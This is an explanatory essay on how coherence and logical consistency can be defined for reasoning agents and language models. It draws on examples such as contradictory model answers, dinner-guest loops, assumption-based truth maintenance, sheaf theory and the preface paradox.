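# Defining coherence for agents that must not contradict themselves, and logical consistency in learned models

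## What it means to ask for a definition of coherence

An agent is coherent when its beliefs, degrees of confidence, predictions and preferences do not contradict one another. Philosophers usually discuss coherence as one part of rationality. Probability theorists have a precise version for degrees of confidence, and researchers have recently started to test language models against several versions. Researchers have not agreed on a general definition, and the existing proposals disagree about some fairly ordinary cases.

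A question-answering system can contradict itself across separate conversations. It might tell one user that A is true, another that B is true if A is, and a third that B is false. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) reported this pattern in Macaw, a question-answering model now well out of date. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet.

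The three answers cannot all be right, though no two of them contradict each other. This is easier to see once the answers are turned into propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) does this for questions about pictures, turning "Is it winter?" and the answer "Yes" into "It is winter". The three answers here become "A", "if A then B" and "not-B". A world assigns true or false to every proposition under discussion in a way that respects their logical relations. In a world where A and B are both true, the answer about B is wrong. If A is true and B is false, the conditional is wrong. If A is false, the answer about A is wrong, whether or not B is true. So any two of the answers are both right in some world, but no world makes all three right. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language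 models and sheaves* (2024) gives another example of this: "the earth is flat", "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth has a blue sky".

The first two answers imply that sparrows have feet, and the third denies it. Mitchell and colleagues remark that in such cases it is difficult to say what the model's "true" belief is. The problem is worse in classical logic, where a set of premises that cannot all be true entails every proposition. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a reasoning benchmark for language models, notes this when explaining how it scores contradictory premises.

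Whether the system is incoherent may depend on what its "no" means. If it had no view about B because the question had never come up, *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), a philosophical paper that defends a general account of coherence, would class it as coherent, because there is a world where A and B are both true and the agent has no belief about B. On this account, the gap becomes incoherent only if the agent also wants to believe B exactly when B is true. Other philosophers do list "believe what follows from your beliefs by this step" among the requirements of coherence. Both sides can agree that the system in the sparrow case is incoherent, provided that "no" means rejecting the proposition and not merely declining to affirm it. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* treats a considered "I don't know" differently from having no view, because it counts suspending judgment as an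 attitude in its own right, and finds it incoherent to suspend judgment on a question that one's own beliefs already settle.

### Which states, which constraints, and what must fit them

A state is any item an agent holds, such as an accepted or rejected proposition, a value it attaches to an outcome, or a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A constraint is a condition on which states an agent may hold together, such as "not both P and not-P". A definition of coherence must specify which states to compare, which constraints apply to them, and what single thing has to fit all the states.

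It makes no sense to ask whether a set of propositions is coherent before saying what attitude the agent takes to them. *Coherence* (Neta 2014) uses the example of a lottery with exactly one winning ticket. Suppose someone believes that one ticket will win, and also believes of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true. Now suppose instead that there are a hundred tickets, and the same person has credence 1 that some ticket will win and credence 0.99 about each ticket that it will lose. These credences in the same propositions are coherent, because they result from giving every ticket the same chance of winning.

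It also matters whose states they are. The answer seems obvious for a human being, but not for a learned model, meaning a system whose behaviour comes from training on data (here mostly a large language model). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three possible holders of beliefs: the base model, a single instance of it running in a particular conversation, and the model while it plays a persona. If beliefs belong to instances, then the three sparrow answers came from three believers, who may disagree without any of them being incoherent. The same paper raises a related puzzle about which of a model's outputs belong in one comparison. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Its beliefs may conflict, or the refusal may never have been a report of belief.

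Researchers can learn about a model's states only by eliciting them, for example through a question format or a probe of the model's internal activations. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) puts each question to the model in an independent session, because in actual use questions come from different people who share no conversation. The paper treats coherence as a property of the responses and leaves open whether they match beliefs in any deeper sense. Starting with the responses seems right, because contradictory answers are a problem for the people who rely on them even if nothing in the model deserves to be called a belief.

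Constraints come from several sources, including logic, as in the sparrow case, and probability theory. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, the model's credence that a stock's next daily return would fall between one standard deviation below zero and zero was 0.4000. Its credence for the range from zero to one standard deviation above was 0.3833. Because the two ranges do not overlap, its credence for the combined range should have been 0.7833, but it was 0.8167. As in the sparrow case, any two of the three credences are consistent with each other, but all three together are not.

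A constraint can also link a proposition to itself across contexts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) requires cross-context consistency, meaning that a model must give a proposition the same credence in every context that counts as merely another way of asking about it, such as another phrasing, language, or question format. A model could satisfy every law of probability within each of two formats and still give the same proposition a credence of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. That model is incoherent only if the definition of coherence includes the cross-context constraint. The ordinary textbook definition for credences cannot express this constraint because it assumes that each proposition has a single credence.

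For agents that plan, the constraints apply to values. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces them with a stored table of Fibonacci numbers, where each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, at least one is wrong, and one can tell without looking at the rest of the table. A planning agent may keep a similar table, called a value function, which records the best final result it can still reach from each situation. Each entry should equal the highest entry among the situations one step ahead. If every earlier entry meets this condition and the entries for the last moment are right, the whole table is right, and an agent that always moves to the situation with the highest value gets the best result available.

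That last example is easy because checking small groups of entries is enough. In the sparrow case, checking the answers two at a time would reveal nothing wrong. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own tests, which a model can pass on every pair of propositions even if no single joint distribution yields all its probabilities. So a definition of coherence needs both a list of constraints and an account of what it means for everything to fit together at once.

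### A working definition

In each case so far, a set of states is coherent when at least one thing of the right kind fits every state in the set. This can serve as a working definition.

| States compared | A typical constraint | What must fit them all |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected propositions | Not both P and not-P | A world |
| Credences | The credences in P and in not-P add up to 1 | A probability distribution over worlds |
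| Preferences or stored values | No preferring a to b, b to c and c to a | A value function |

The first row is usually called consistency, and the second probabilistic coherence. Credences are coherent in this second sense, meaning they fit a distribution, exactly when no one can assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own prices that loses the agent money in every world.

The closest definition in the philosophical literature is in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, which uses possible worlds throughout. It counts an agent's attitudes as coherent when some logically possible world satisfies all of them (the beliefs are true, the agent carries out the intentions) while the agent's psychology stays as described. The condition on psychology covers incoherence that comes from lacking an attitude. For example, someone might intend an end and believe that achieving it requires intending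 the means now, yet not intend the means. Their attitudes could all be satisfied only in a world where they do intend the means, but the description of their psychology would be false in that world, so their attitudes are incoherent.

This account has trouble with credences, since a proposition is either true or false in each world and so no world matches a credence of 0.7. The paper's main repair is to compare sets of credences by accuracy, counting a set as incoherent if some other set would have been closer to the truth in every possible world. The working definition instead requires credences to fit a distribution over worlds rather than a single world. In the standard setting, both approaches count the same credences as incoherent. But the working definition now depends heavily on the phrase "of the right kind", and a sceptic could fairly complain that the table contains three definitions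 with only a family resemblance. How much that resemblance matters depends on how well the pattern holds up on harder cases.

Some notions of coherence do not fit it in any case, including one from cognitive science. The textbook chapter *Coherence* describes a system that accepts or rejects elements under positive constraints (accept both or reject both) and negative ones (accept exactly one), and that looks for the most coherent division. If there are three elements with a negative constraint between each pair, accepting one and rejecting the other two satisfies two of the three constraints. No division does better, so this one is maximally coherent even though it violates a constraint. Coherence in this sense is the best compromise available, which may well be a better description of how people make up their minds.

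Other accounts measure coherence by how strongly propositions support one another. Shogenji's measure, which Neta criticises, divides the probability that all the propositions are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Five independent propositions, each with probability one half, score 1. If the same information is restated as two propositions, the conjunction of all five and the second of the five, the score becomes 2. Neta finds it implausible that coherence should depend on how the content is divided into propositions, and he seems right. The working definition avoids this objection because the same worlds fit both sets. But it ignores support, so it counts a set of unrelated beliefs as coherent just as readily as a unified theory.

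Neta proposes defining coherence as compliance with all the requirements of rationality that concern combinations of attitudes, not single attitudes that would be irrational on their own. This definition covers experiences and plans as well as beliefs, but it is hard to use as a test because one has to know what rationality requires before one can say what is coherent.

Many philosophers think it is incoherent to believe that you ought to apologise and intend not to. The working definition counts this as coherent, because the belief can be true and the intention carried out in the same world. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* mostly accepts this result and suggests that the failing, if there is one, is a failure to respond to reasons. Readers who find that unconvincing can treat the case as a counterexample to the definition.

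### Coherence, truth and fluency

Coherent states can be wildly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent because a single distribution, which assigns that outcome probability 1, fits all of the forecaster's credences. Likewise, the system in the opening case could become consistent by denying that sparrows are birds. If all of an agent's beliefs are true, they are consistent, because the actual world fits them, so an inconsistency shows that at least one belief is false, though not which one.

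People who grade language model outputs need this distinction. The rubric in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) marks a response as logically inconsistent when its parts are incompatible or its conclusion conflicts with its own premises. Under this rubric, a factual error alone does not count as a logical inconsistency.

In everyday use, "coherent" also describes text that reads smoothly and stays on topic. Language models produce such text very reliably, so it is easy to confuse this sense with logical consistency. A fluent paragraph can deny in its last sentence what it asserted in its first, and a random list of true sentences from an almanac is consistent but barely readable. Fluency is also a property of a single stretch of text, so the three sparrow answers could each be written in flawless prose, in separate conversations, and still contradict one another.

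### Why the theory of ideal agents needs the condition

Agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, relies heavily on coherence. Standard probability theory, for example, requires that whenever A implies B, an agent's credence in A is no higher than its credence in B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reasoner with limited time cannot meet this requirement, because it has not yet worked out what implies what, and proposes a weaker criterion that such a reasoner can meet. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* turns to action, and argues that a system whose value function breaks the step-by-step conditions does not maximise any utility function over final outcomes, where a utility function scores outcomes by how good they are for the agent. Predicting a system's behaviour from what it maximises therefore assumes that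 the conditions hold, at least roughly. This qualification is a weak point, because the essay says its arguments should survive small violations but does not work this out.

There is no particular reason to expect training to make a model meet such conditions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that many studies have found training on large question-answering datasets insufficient to make models logically consistent. Shea argues more generally, in *Representation and Agency*, that if we identify an agent's goals purely from patterns in its behaviour, some coherence is built in, since incoherent behaviour would not have shown the pattern. But if the goals are real internal representations, each could be present without fitting the rest, and engineers who want unity of purpose will have to supply it through architecture or training.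 *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier systems against one law of probability and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold.

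## Consistency of yes/no beliefs, pair by pair and all together

For yes/no beliefs, the working definition requires a single world in which everything the agent accepts is true. Logicians call a set of propositions satisfiable when there is such a world. Rejecting P counts here as accepting not-P. Weaker conditions are often easier to check, and people settle for them all the time. An editor who compares each new claim in a manuscript with each earlier one, for example, is checking pairs. There is also a stronger condition, which requires the agent to accept whatever follows from its beliefs. From weakest to strongest, the conditions are:

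| Condition | What it requires | Beliefs that meet it but fail the next one |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit contradiction | The agent never accepts a proposition along with its negation | "It is raining and cold"; "It is not raining" |
| Pairwise consistency | For every two beliefs, some world makes both true | A = B; B = C; A ≠ C |
| k-wise consistency | For every group of up to k beliefs, some world makes them all true | A ring of k + 1 "same" and "different" beliefs |
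| Consistency | One world makes all the beliefs true | A; if A then B; no view about B |
| Consistency with closure | The beliefs are consistent, and the agent accepts everything that follows from them | |

The weakest condition rules out only explicit contradictions, meaning belief in both a sentence and its negation. An agent can meet it and still believe both "It is raining and cold" and "It is not raining". These cannot both be true, but neither is the negation of the other, since the negation of the first is "It is not both raining and cold". A program can check for explicit contradictions by comparing strings of symbols, without working out what the beliefs imply.

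### Three beliefs in a loop

Suppose that A, B and C are the propositions that Ann, Bob and Cara, respectively, are coming to dinner. "A = B" means that Ann and Bob will either both come or both stay away, and "A ≠ C" means that exactly one of Ann and Cara will come. The host believes A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. The eight possible guest lists fall into four patterns, because swapping "comes" and "stays away" for all three guests doesn't change whether each of these beliefs is true.

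| Pattern | A = B | B = C | A ≠ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three guests do the same | true | true | false |
| Cara differs from the other two | true | false | true |
| Ann differs from the other two | false | true | true |
| Bob differs from the other two | false | false | false |

Any two of the beliefs are true together in one of the rows, but no row makes all three true. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the same example for a team of AI agents, each of which owns one variable and reconciles it with its neighbours. The propositions might be "uses version 2 of the data format" or "the deadline has moved". Every handoff between two agents then passes review, although the combined result is impossible.

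To see why, we can write 0 for "same" and 1 for "different" and add the numbers around the loop. Going all the way round from Ann must lead back to the starting answer, so the total must be even, but here it is 1. The argument works for a ring of any size. In a ring of ten guests, for example, the host could believe that nine links are "same" and one is "different". Any nine of these beliefs can be true together, but all ten cannot. So for every k, there are inconsistent sets of beliefs that pass a consistency check on every group of k beliefs, which Heng proves with a similar puzzle.

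Pairwise consistency is also flawed as a definition because it depends on how the beliefs are divided up. The host might merge A = B and B = C into one belief, that all three guests will come or all three will stay away. This belief contradicts A ≠ C, so the host now fails the pairwise check, although the host's view of the dinner has not changed. Neta's complaint about Shogenji's measure therefore applies to pairwise consistency too, though not to the consistency of the whole set. Local consistency is better seen as a test that can reveal a contradiction than as a definition of not having one.

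Such loops occur in real data. An ontology, in computing, is a formal vocabulary of classes, and people who combine ontologies add "same as" links between their classes. A chain of these links can start at one class and end at a different class in the same ontology, which implies that the two classes are the same. Heng reports such collisions, which no pairwise check can detect, in 23 of 45 public networks of linked ontologies. When AI agents that each had a partial view merged ontologies, they created collisions in 9 of 40 merges. A pairwise check flagged none of the nine, and a check on the whole network removed them all. The exact counts deserve some caution because Heng is the sole author, works at a company, Tote AI, and had not yet released the code.

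### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

A program that reasons from assumptions needs to record which combinations of them have led to a contradiction. The truth maintenance system (TMS) in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) stores these combinations as "nogoods". A TMS is the part of a problem-solving program that tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Adding assumptions to a nogood never removes the contradiction, so every larger set that contains a nogood is also a nogood, and the system needs to store only the minimal ones.

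With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so five assumptions, numbered 1 to 5, give 32. If {1, 2, 5} is a nogood, it rules out four of these: itself and the three larger sets that contain it. A nogood with two members would rule out eight, so small contradictions save the most work. De Kleer found that contradictions among one or two assumptions were common, and handled them with separate, faster machinery.

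The stored nogoods also keep later conclusions from depending on contradictory combinations of assumptions. In an example from de Kleer, x + y = 1 holds under the assumptions {1, 2} and also under {2, 3, 4}, while x = 1 holds under {1, 3} and under {4, 5}. The conclusion y = 0 needs both equations, so the system merges each of the first two sets with each of the other two, giving {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. It drops {1, 2, 3, 4} because {1, 2, 3} is sufficient, and {1, 2, 4, 5} because it contains the nogood {1, 2, 5}. This leaves y = 0 holding under {1, 2, 3} and under {2, 3, 4, 5}. Earlier systems of this type required everything currently believed to be consistent, whereas de Kleer's discards only what depends on a contradiction.

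For a finite stock of possible beliefs, checking every group of k beliefs for consistency is enough exactly when no minimal nogood has more than k members. The host's three beliefs form a minimal nogood, and so do the ten beliefs in the ring. However, the system records a nogood only after the rest of the program has derived the contradiction, so a set that contains no recorded nogood may still be inconsistent.

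One can also define consistency by listing which sets are allowed. Dana Scott introduced information systems in 1982 for the mathematical theory of computation. Each system has a set of tokens, or pieces of information, and specifies which finite sets of tokens are consistent and which tokens those sets entail. The axioms require each token to be consistent on its own, every subset of a consistent set to be consistent, and a consistent set to remain consistent when a token it entails is added. They don't mention worlds or truth. For the dinner host, the consistent sets include each belief and each pair, but not all three. Some later writers call an information system "coherent" when every finite set whose members are pairwise consistent is itself consistent. By that definition, the host's system is not coherent, whether or not anyone holds all three beliefs.

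The objects an information system describes are sets of tokens that include everything they entail and whose finite subsets are all consistent. This closely matches the last of the five conditions. Most of the other conditions are equivalent for an agent that accepts everything that follows from its beliefs. In classical logic, if such an agent's beliefs were inconsistent, it would have to accept both P and not-P for every P, and the simplest check would find the contradiction. The conditions in between matter only because real agents have not drawn all the consequences of what they believe. An agent that had done so would be logically omniscient. If it accepted A, it would also have to accept "A or B", "A or B or C", and so on without end.

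### Agreement on overlaps

Sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics, studies when local information fits together into a global whole. A sheaf must satisfy two conditions, which *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (Schmid, 2025) calls locality and gluing. Locality means that two global descriptions are identical if they agree on every piece. Gluing means that if local descriptions agree wherever they overlap, some global description matches each of them on its piece.

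Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, apply these ideas to quantum physics, where an experimenter cannot always perform all measurements together. They group measurements that can be performed together into sets called contexts, and ask whether the results in all the contexts could come from one assignment of outcomes to every measurement. If we replace measurements with propositions and outcomes with truth values, the question becomes whether a set of beliefs is consistent.

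In the dinner example, the contexts are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. If we assign definite truth values in each context, and the values match wherever two contexts overlap, they always fit together into one global assignment. Abramsky and Brandenburger call this fact "quite trivial", since one only has to combine the values. Under the host's beliefs, the values cannot match on every overlap. If Ann and Bob are both coming in the first context, and Bob and Cara are both coming in the second, then the third has to leave out either Ann or Cara, so it disagrees with another context about one of them.

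Disagreements of this kind are visible on the overlap. In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (2026) measure them when a scientific theory is applied to new conditions. Simply adding velocities works for slow objects but not for very fast ones, so they fit one law at low speeds and another at high speeds, then compare the two at the speeds in between. Fitted laws never match perfectly, so Olivieri and Hernández score the size of the mismatch instead of requiring exact agreement.

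The dinner problem becomes hard to spot when each context lists only what is possible. Under A = B, Ann and Bob both come or neither does. Under B = C, the same holds for Bob and Cara. Under A ≠ C, exactly one of Ann and Cara comes. Each list leaves open whether either of its guests will come, so any two lists agree about the guest they share, yet no combination of guests is compatible with all three. Heng points out that AI agents usually exchange this sort of information, such as plans, ranges and constraints, rather than settled values.

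Macaw's answers about sparrows were also consistent in pairs and inconsistent together, but here comparing the possibilities each answer leaves open does reveal the problem. "A sparrow is a bird" rules out the possibility that a sparrow is not a bird, while "If a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" leaves it open. Removing the possibilities in which a sparrow is not a bird leaves only the one in which it is a bird and has feet, which contradicts the remaining answer. A "pairwise check" can therefore mean either of two things. The weaker check requires that every two beliefs can be true together, and the stricter one requires that they leave open the same options for any propositions they share. The sparrow answers pass only the weaker check.

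Possibilities can also fail to fit together in a milder way. One of Abramsky and Brandenburger's examples, a model named after the physicist Lucien Hardy, can be retold as a dinner with four guests. The host believes that Bob or Cara will come, that Ann or Dev will come, and that Cara and Dev will not both come. These beliefs are consistent, since Ann and Bob could come without the others. The host also thinks it possible that neither Ann nor Bob will come. But then both Cara and Dev would have to come, which the host has ruled out. Again the lists of possibilities agree on every overlap. The host treats as possible something that the beliefs together exclude, which is a failure of closure rather than consistency.

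Abramsky and Brandenburger distinguish this from strong contextuality, where no global assignment is compatible with the local possibilities. For measurements with two outcomes, they prove that strong contextuality holds exactly when a formula joining the possibilities of every context is unsatisfiable. Their framework also covers probabilities, so the triangle has a counterpart for credences.

### When checking neighbours is enough

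Agreement on overlaps guarantees consistency when the groups of propositions can be arranged in a tree so that any proposition shared by two groups also appears in every group on the path between them. Heng credits this theorem, which comes from database theory, to Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis.

A tree helps because we can choose possibilities one group at a time without creating a conflict. We can start with any group, pick one of the possibilities it leaves open, and move outwards to its neighbours. Each neighbour has at least one possibility that matches this choice, because the two lists agree about what they share. Separate branches never meet again further out, so a later choice on one branch cannot conflict with a choice on another. The sparrow answers form a tree, which is why striking out possibilities exposed the contradiction. The dinner groups cannot form a tree, because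 if {B, C} sits between {A, B} and {A, C}, Ann appears at both ends but not in the middle, and the other arrangements have the same problem with Bob or Cara.

A loop removes the guarantee of consistency, but the beliefs may still be consistent. If the host had believed A = C instead of A ≠ C, the beliefs would have been consistent despite the same loop. The other half of the theorem is only that, whenever the overlaps do not form a tree, there are constraints that agree on every overlap but conflict overall.

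Heng notes that a team forms a tree when a planner hands over to a coder, who then hands over to a tester. A team also forms a tree if everyone reconciles only with a coordinator who holds all the shared information. Three groups that each share an interface with the other two form a loop. The coordinator, however, has to take on the joint problem. Someone who kept track of Ann, Bob and Cara together would find at once that no guest list works, but only by taking on the three-way problem.

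Sometimes the content of the beliefs makes local checks sufficient, whatever the shape of the overlaps. Suppose several witnesses each place an event within some interval, such as "between two and four o'clock", and every two intervals overlap. Then all the intervals share at least one moment, because the latest start comes no later than the earliest finish. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem. In d dimensions, a finite number of convex regions (regions without dents or holes) all share a point if every group of d + 1 of them does. Local checks are also sufficient for the conditions on a planning agent's value function.

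### The cost of checking

A set of beliefs built from n basic propositions with "and", "or" and "not" is consistent if some assignment of true and false to those propositions makes every belief true. The obvious way to check is to try all 2ⁿ assignments, which for a hundred propositions is about 10³⁰. Testing one assignment is quick, but finding one that works can be hard. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into it. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also solve a huge range of scheduling and routing problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Cook's result concerns the worst case, however, and modern solvers handle many very large practical problems.

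Checking small groups of beliefs can also take a lot of computation. A hundred beliefs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but about 17 trillion groups of ten. Even a single belief can be so complicated that checking whether it could be true is as hard as the general problem.

The structure of the beliefs often matters more than their number. According to Heng, the time needed for n variables grows roughly as n × dʷ⁺¹, where d is the number of values each variable can take and w is the treewidth, a measure of how far the overlaps are from forming a tree. For a hundred yes/no propositions in a chain, w is 1 and the formula gives 400 steps. With a treewidth of 20, it gives about 200 million, which is still manageable. If every proposition is linked to every other, the treewidth is 99 and the formula offers no improvement on trying every combination. Contradictions may also involve only a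 few beliefs. De Kleer considered his system practical with as many as a thousand assumptions, because when most combinations are impossible, the contradictions can usually be found within small groups of assumptions.

"Same" and "different" beliefs are easy to check for consistency, even when they contain many loops. One assumes that the first guest is coming, follows the links to work out what everyone else must do, and then checks each unused link. The triangle needs only one such check. Repairing inconsistent beliefs can be much harder. In the triangle, reversing any one of the three beliefs restores consistency, but Heng shows that for large networks, finding the smallest number of beliefs to reverse is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability.

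Occasionally a short argument makes the search unnecessary. Abramsky and Brandenburger discuss 18 yes/no measurements in nine groups of four, with each measurement in exactly two groups. Suppose someone believes that exactly one measurement in each group will give "yes". We can show that this belief is inconsistent without trying all 262,144 ways to assign the answers. Adding up the "yes" answers from each group must give nine, but this counts each "yes" twice, so the total must be even. Nobody knows whether every inconsistent set of propositional beliefs has a reasonably short proof of its inconsistency.

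Beliefs that use "every" and "some" are even harder to check for consistency. First-order logic covers statements such as "every person has a parent", and results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that consistency in this logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every finite set of sentences. This is because one can describe the run of a computer program in sentences that are consistent exactly when the program never stops. A systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if the set is inconsistent, but it may go on forever if the set is consistent.

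All of this concerns finite sets of beliefs, but an agent that accepts every consequence of its beliefs has infinitely many. Propositional and first-order logic are both compact, so an infinite set of sentences is consistent whenever all its finite subsets are. Any contradiction therefore comes from a finite number of beliefs, and every minimal nogood is finite. In these logics, Scott's specification of which finite sets are consistent also determines which infinite sets are. Minimal nogoods can still be arbitrarily large, as rings of "same" and "different" beliefs show.

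Compactness can fail once beliefs go beyond first-order logic. Someone might believe that there are only finitely many stars, that there is at least one star, that there are at least two, and so on for every whole number. Any finite selection of these beliefs could be true together, but not all of them. First-order logic avoids this counterexample only because it cannot express "there are only finitely many".

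## Whether all of an agent's beliefs must be consistent together

Full consistency is hard to check, and it may also be too strict a requirement. Careful people sometimes hold beliefs that they know cannot all be true, and it is not obvious that they should stop. The standard example is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. An author has researched a book thoroughly and believes every claim in it. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject turned out to contain mistakes, so she believes, and writes in the preface, that hers must contain at least one.

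### The preface paradox

Suppose the book makes 100 claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The paradox comes from three assumptions:

1. The author may reasonably believe each of the 100 claims, because she has checked each one and is 99% confident of it.
2. She may reasonably believe that at least one claim is false. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves about 0.63 for at least one mistake. The record of earlier books points the same way.
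3. A reasonable person's beliefs are consistent.

These assumptions conflict because her 101 beliefs cannot all be true. The beliefs form a minimal nogood, since the rest could all be true if she gave up any one of them. She would therefore pass a consistency check on every group of up to 100 of these beliefs.

The conflict becomes more obvious if she may also believe any conjunction of things she believes. She can then combine the first two claims, add the third, and so on until she believes that the whole book is correct, which her preface denies. Combining the first two claims lowers her credence only from 0.99 to 0.98, but by the end it has fallen to about 0.37.

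The paradox remains even if 0.63 is too little support for a belief. Suppose the author believes only what she is at least 99% sure of. If her claims are independent and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, she needs 459 of them before she can believe on these grounds that at least one is false. Plenty of history books make more claims than that. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that about 100 claims can be enough, but only if the mistakes rarely occur together.

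### What the author can give up

Many philosophers blame the paradox on yes/no belief. The author's credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.63 in there being a mistake fit a single probability distribution, so they are coherent. On this view, "she believes it" is just a rough way of saying that her credence is high. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) defends a position of this kind, arguing that logic constrains rational credences but does not require yes/no beliefs to be consistent. Christensen also argues that a fully consistent author would be strange, because if she believed all her claims and everything that followed from them, she would have to believe that she qualified for a prize for a book without a single mistake.

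This reply requires an account of what credences are. Easwaran lists several difficulties, including whether human minds contain anything as precise as a real number and why belief should begin at one threshold rather than another. People also assert and deny things outright, as Macaw did about sparrows, and a theory of credences alone does not determine which combinations of such assertions are acceptable.

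Other philosophers, including Neta, still require consistency. Neta remarks that when we write our prefaces we admit to lacking coherence. He allows some agents to be more coherent than others, so he can regard the author as falling slightly short of an ideal. But she has no good way to meet that ideal. She must either take back the preface, even though errors were found in every earlier book, or take back at least one claim, although her evidence doesn't single any out. She could suspend judgment about all 100 claims, but then she would have nothing to assert in the book.

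The remaining option is to let her keep all 101 beliefs. Dropping the rule about conjunctions is not enough. She would no longer have to believe that the book is free of mistakes, but her beliefs would still be inconsistent. Someone who takes this option also has to give up the third assumption, and should say what replaces it, since we do not want to excuse every contradiction.

Easwaran derives a replacement for the consistency requirement from the idea that an agent wants to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods. Each true belief gains R points, each false one loses W points, where W is assumed to be at least R, and having no belief about a proposition scores zero. A set of beliefs is incoherent if some other set would score at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one.

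This standard still rules out believing both P and not-P when W is larger than R, because the pair gains R and loses W whether or not P is true, so dropping both is always better. It also requires an agent who believes "It is raining and cold" to believe "It is cold", because swapping the first belief for the second would never lower the score and would raise it if the day were cold and dry. Together, these requirements mean that any two of an agent's beliefs must be consistent with each other. If P and Q could not both be true, P would imply not-Q, so an agent who believed P and Q would also have to believe not-Q, which the standard rules out.

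Larger inconsistent groups of beliefs are harder to rule out. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at most n − 1 of them are, so their score is at most (n − 1)R − W. When W is more than (n − 1)R, their score is negative in every world, and the agent would do better to drop the whole group. If W is 99 times R, every inconsistent group of fewer than 100 beliefs is therefore incoherent, but the argument does not apply to the author's 101 beliefs.

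The same points explain why belief might have a threshold. Believing a proposition with probability p has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive exactly when p is greater than W/(R + W). If W is 99 times R, the threshold is 0.99. Easwaran proves that an agent is coherent in his sense if, for some probability distribution that gives every possible situation a probability above zero, it believes every proposition above the threshold and none below it. He treats the distribution as a mathematical summary of the agent's beliefs, whereas the Bayesian reply treats credences as the real states and belief as the summary.

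A low threshold produces odd results, however. Suppose that exactly one of three lottery tickets will win, and someone believes of each ticket that it will lose. Whichever ticket wins, two of these beliefs are true and one is false, for a score of 2R − W. If W is less than 2R, the person can be coherent while believing both that every ticket will lose and that one will win. Macaw's three answers about sparrows are incoherent by this argument only if W is more than 2R.

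In *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015), Easwaran and Branden Fitelson worked out the case where all mistakes count equally. They consider an agent who either believes or disbelieves each proposition under discussion. The agent is incoherent exactly when, in some group of its judgments, at least half are mistaken in every world and more than half are mistaken in some world. Reversing every judgment in that group would never lead to more mistakes and would sometimes lead to fewer. The author's beliefs pass this test, but so do Macaw's three answers taken alone, because only one is wrong if sparrows are birds with feet. *Epistemic inconsistency and categorical coherence* cites Easwaran and Fitelson's work as showing that particular kinds of inconsistency make a set of beliefs irrational.

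That seems too lenient, and the natural repair is to increase the penalty for false beliefs. A higher penalty can rule out holding all the sparrow answers while still allowing the preface beliefs, because three propositions that cannot all be true cannot all have probabilities above two thirds, but a hundred and one such propositions can each be nearly certain.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

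Some inconsistencies survive because the agent never brings the relevant beliefs together. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true, but not all three. Lewis attributed the mistake to his beliefs being divided into consistent fragments that guided him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker argued similarly in *Inquiry* (1984) that a coherent picture of the world can guide each of a person's actions even if no single picture guides them all. On this view, an agent's beliefs must be consistent within each fragment but need not be consistent across fragments.

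Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decision. Their example is a crossword solver who needs a word ending in "MT". She knows how to spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in those letters, but the word does not occur to her, so she leaves the squares blank. Elga and Rayo describe her with a table that has one row for when she has "dreamt" in mind and another for when she does not. Each row contains its own coherent probability distribution, and she should choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row that applies. Her beliefs depend on the whole table, so a low probability for the correct spelling in one row does not mean that she has forgotten it.

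Compartments could make the consistency requirement almost empty. If each belief had its own compartment, an agent could believe both that it is raining and that it is not, and every compartment would still be consistent. Only a self-contradictory belief would count as incoherent, so the requirement would be weaker than even the ban on explicit contradictions. Macaw's answers could likewise be put into three compartments and counted as consistent. The same could be done whenever a language model's answers varied with context.

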